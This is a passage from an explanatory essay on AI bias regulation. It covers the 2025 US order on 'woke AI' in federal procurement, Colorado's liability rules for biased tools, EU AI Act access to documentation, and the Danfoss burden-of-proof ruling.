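The Trump administration does want bias it considers "woke" removed. A July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, limits which language models federal agencies may buy. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, apparently a reference to Gemini's image generator.

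The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological "dogma", which is not a neutral choice, and complete neutrality may be impossible.

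A vendor can meet much of the second principle through disclosure. The order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by sharing a model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations, and it directs agencies to avoid demanding the model's parameters where practicable. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy, documentation such as a model card, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

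This disclosure resembles Fisher and colleagues' system transparency, which doesn't stop a slant from influencing people. Disclosure doesn't satisfy the first principle, so a vendor can't excuse a picture of a Black Founding Father by publishing the instruction that produced it. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a vendor that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for the removal of its model.

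### When good records don't help

The newer laws and standards place more emphasis on measuring and recording bias than on promising to eliminate it. This suits rules that cover many different systems, because legislators could not specify in advance which disparities are errors, which are real, and which are justified.

Following such rules doesn't make a discriminatory decision lawful. Colorado's law states that compliance is no defence to a claim under any other law, and that using software doesn't excuse discrimination. A court can divide responsibility between the software's developer and the employer according to their fault. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so an employer generally can't buy a biased tool and rely on the vendor's promise to cover the damages. Schwartz and colleagues also say that their guidance creates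 no legal defence.

Records can also help people who challenge a system. If a hiring tool's model card shows that it scores women lower for reasons unrelated to the job, an employer who uses it anyway will struggle to claim ignorance. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documentation through market surveillance authorities when they need it for their work.

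In the EU, a company's decision not to measure bias can backfire, even if it seems the safer choice. In a 1989 case about the Danish employers' association and the company Danfoss, the Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that nobody could tell why women earned less on average. It ruled that in such a case the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate.
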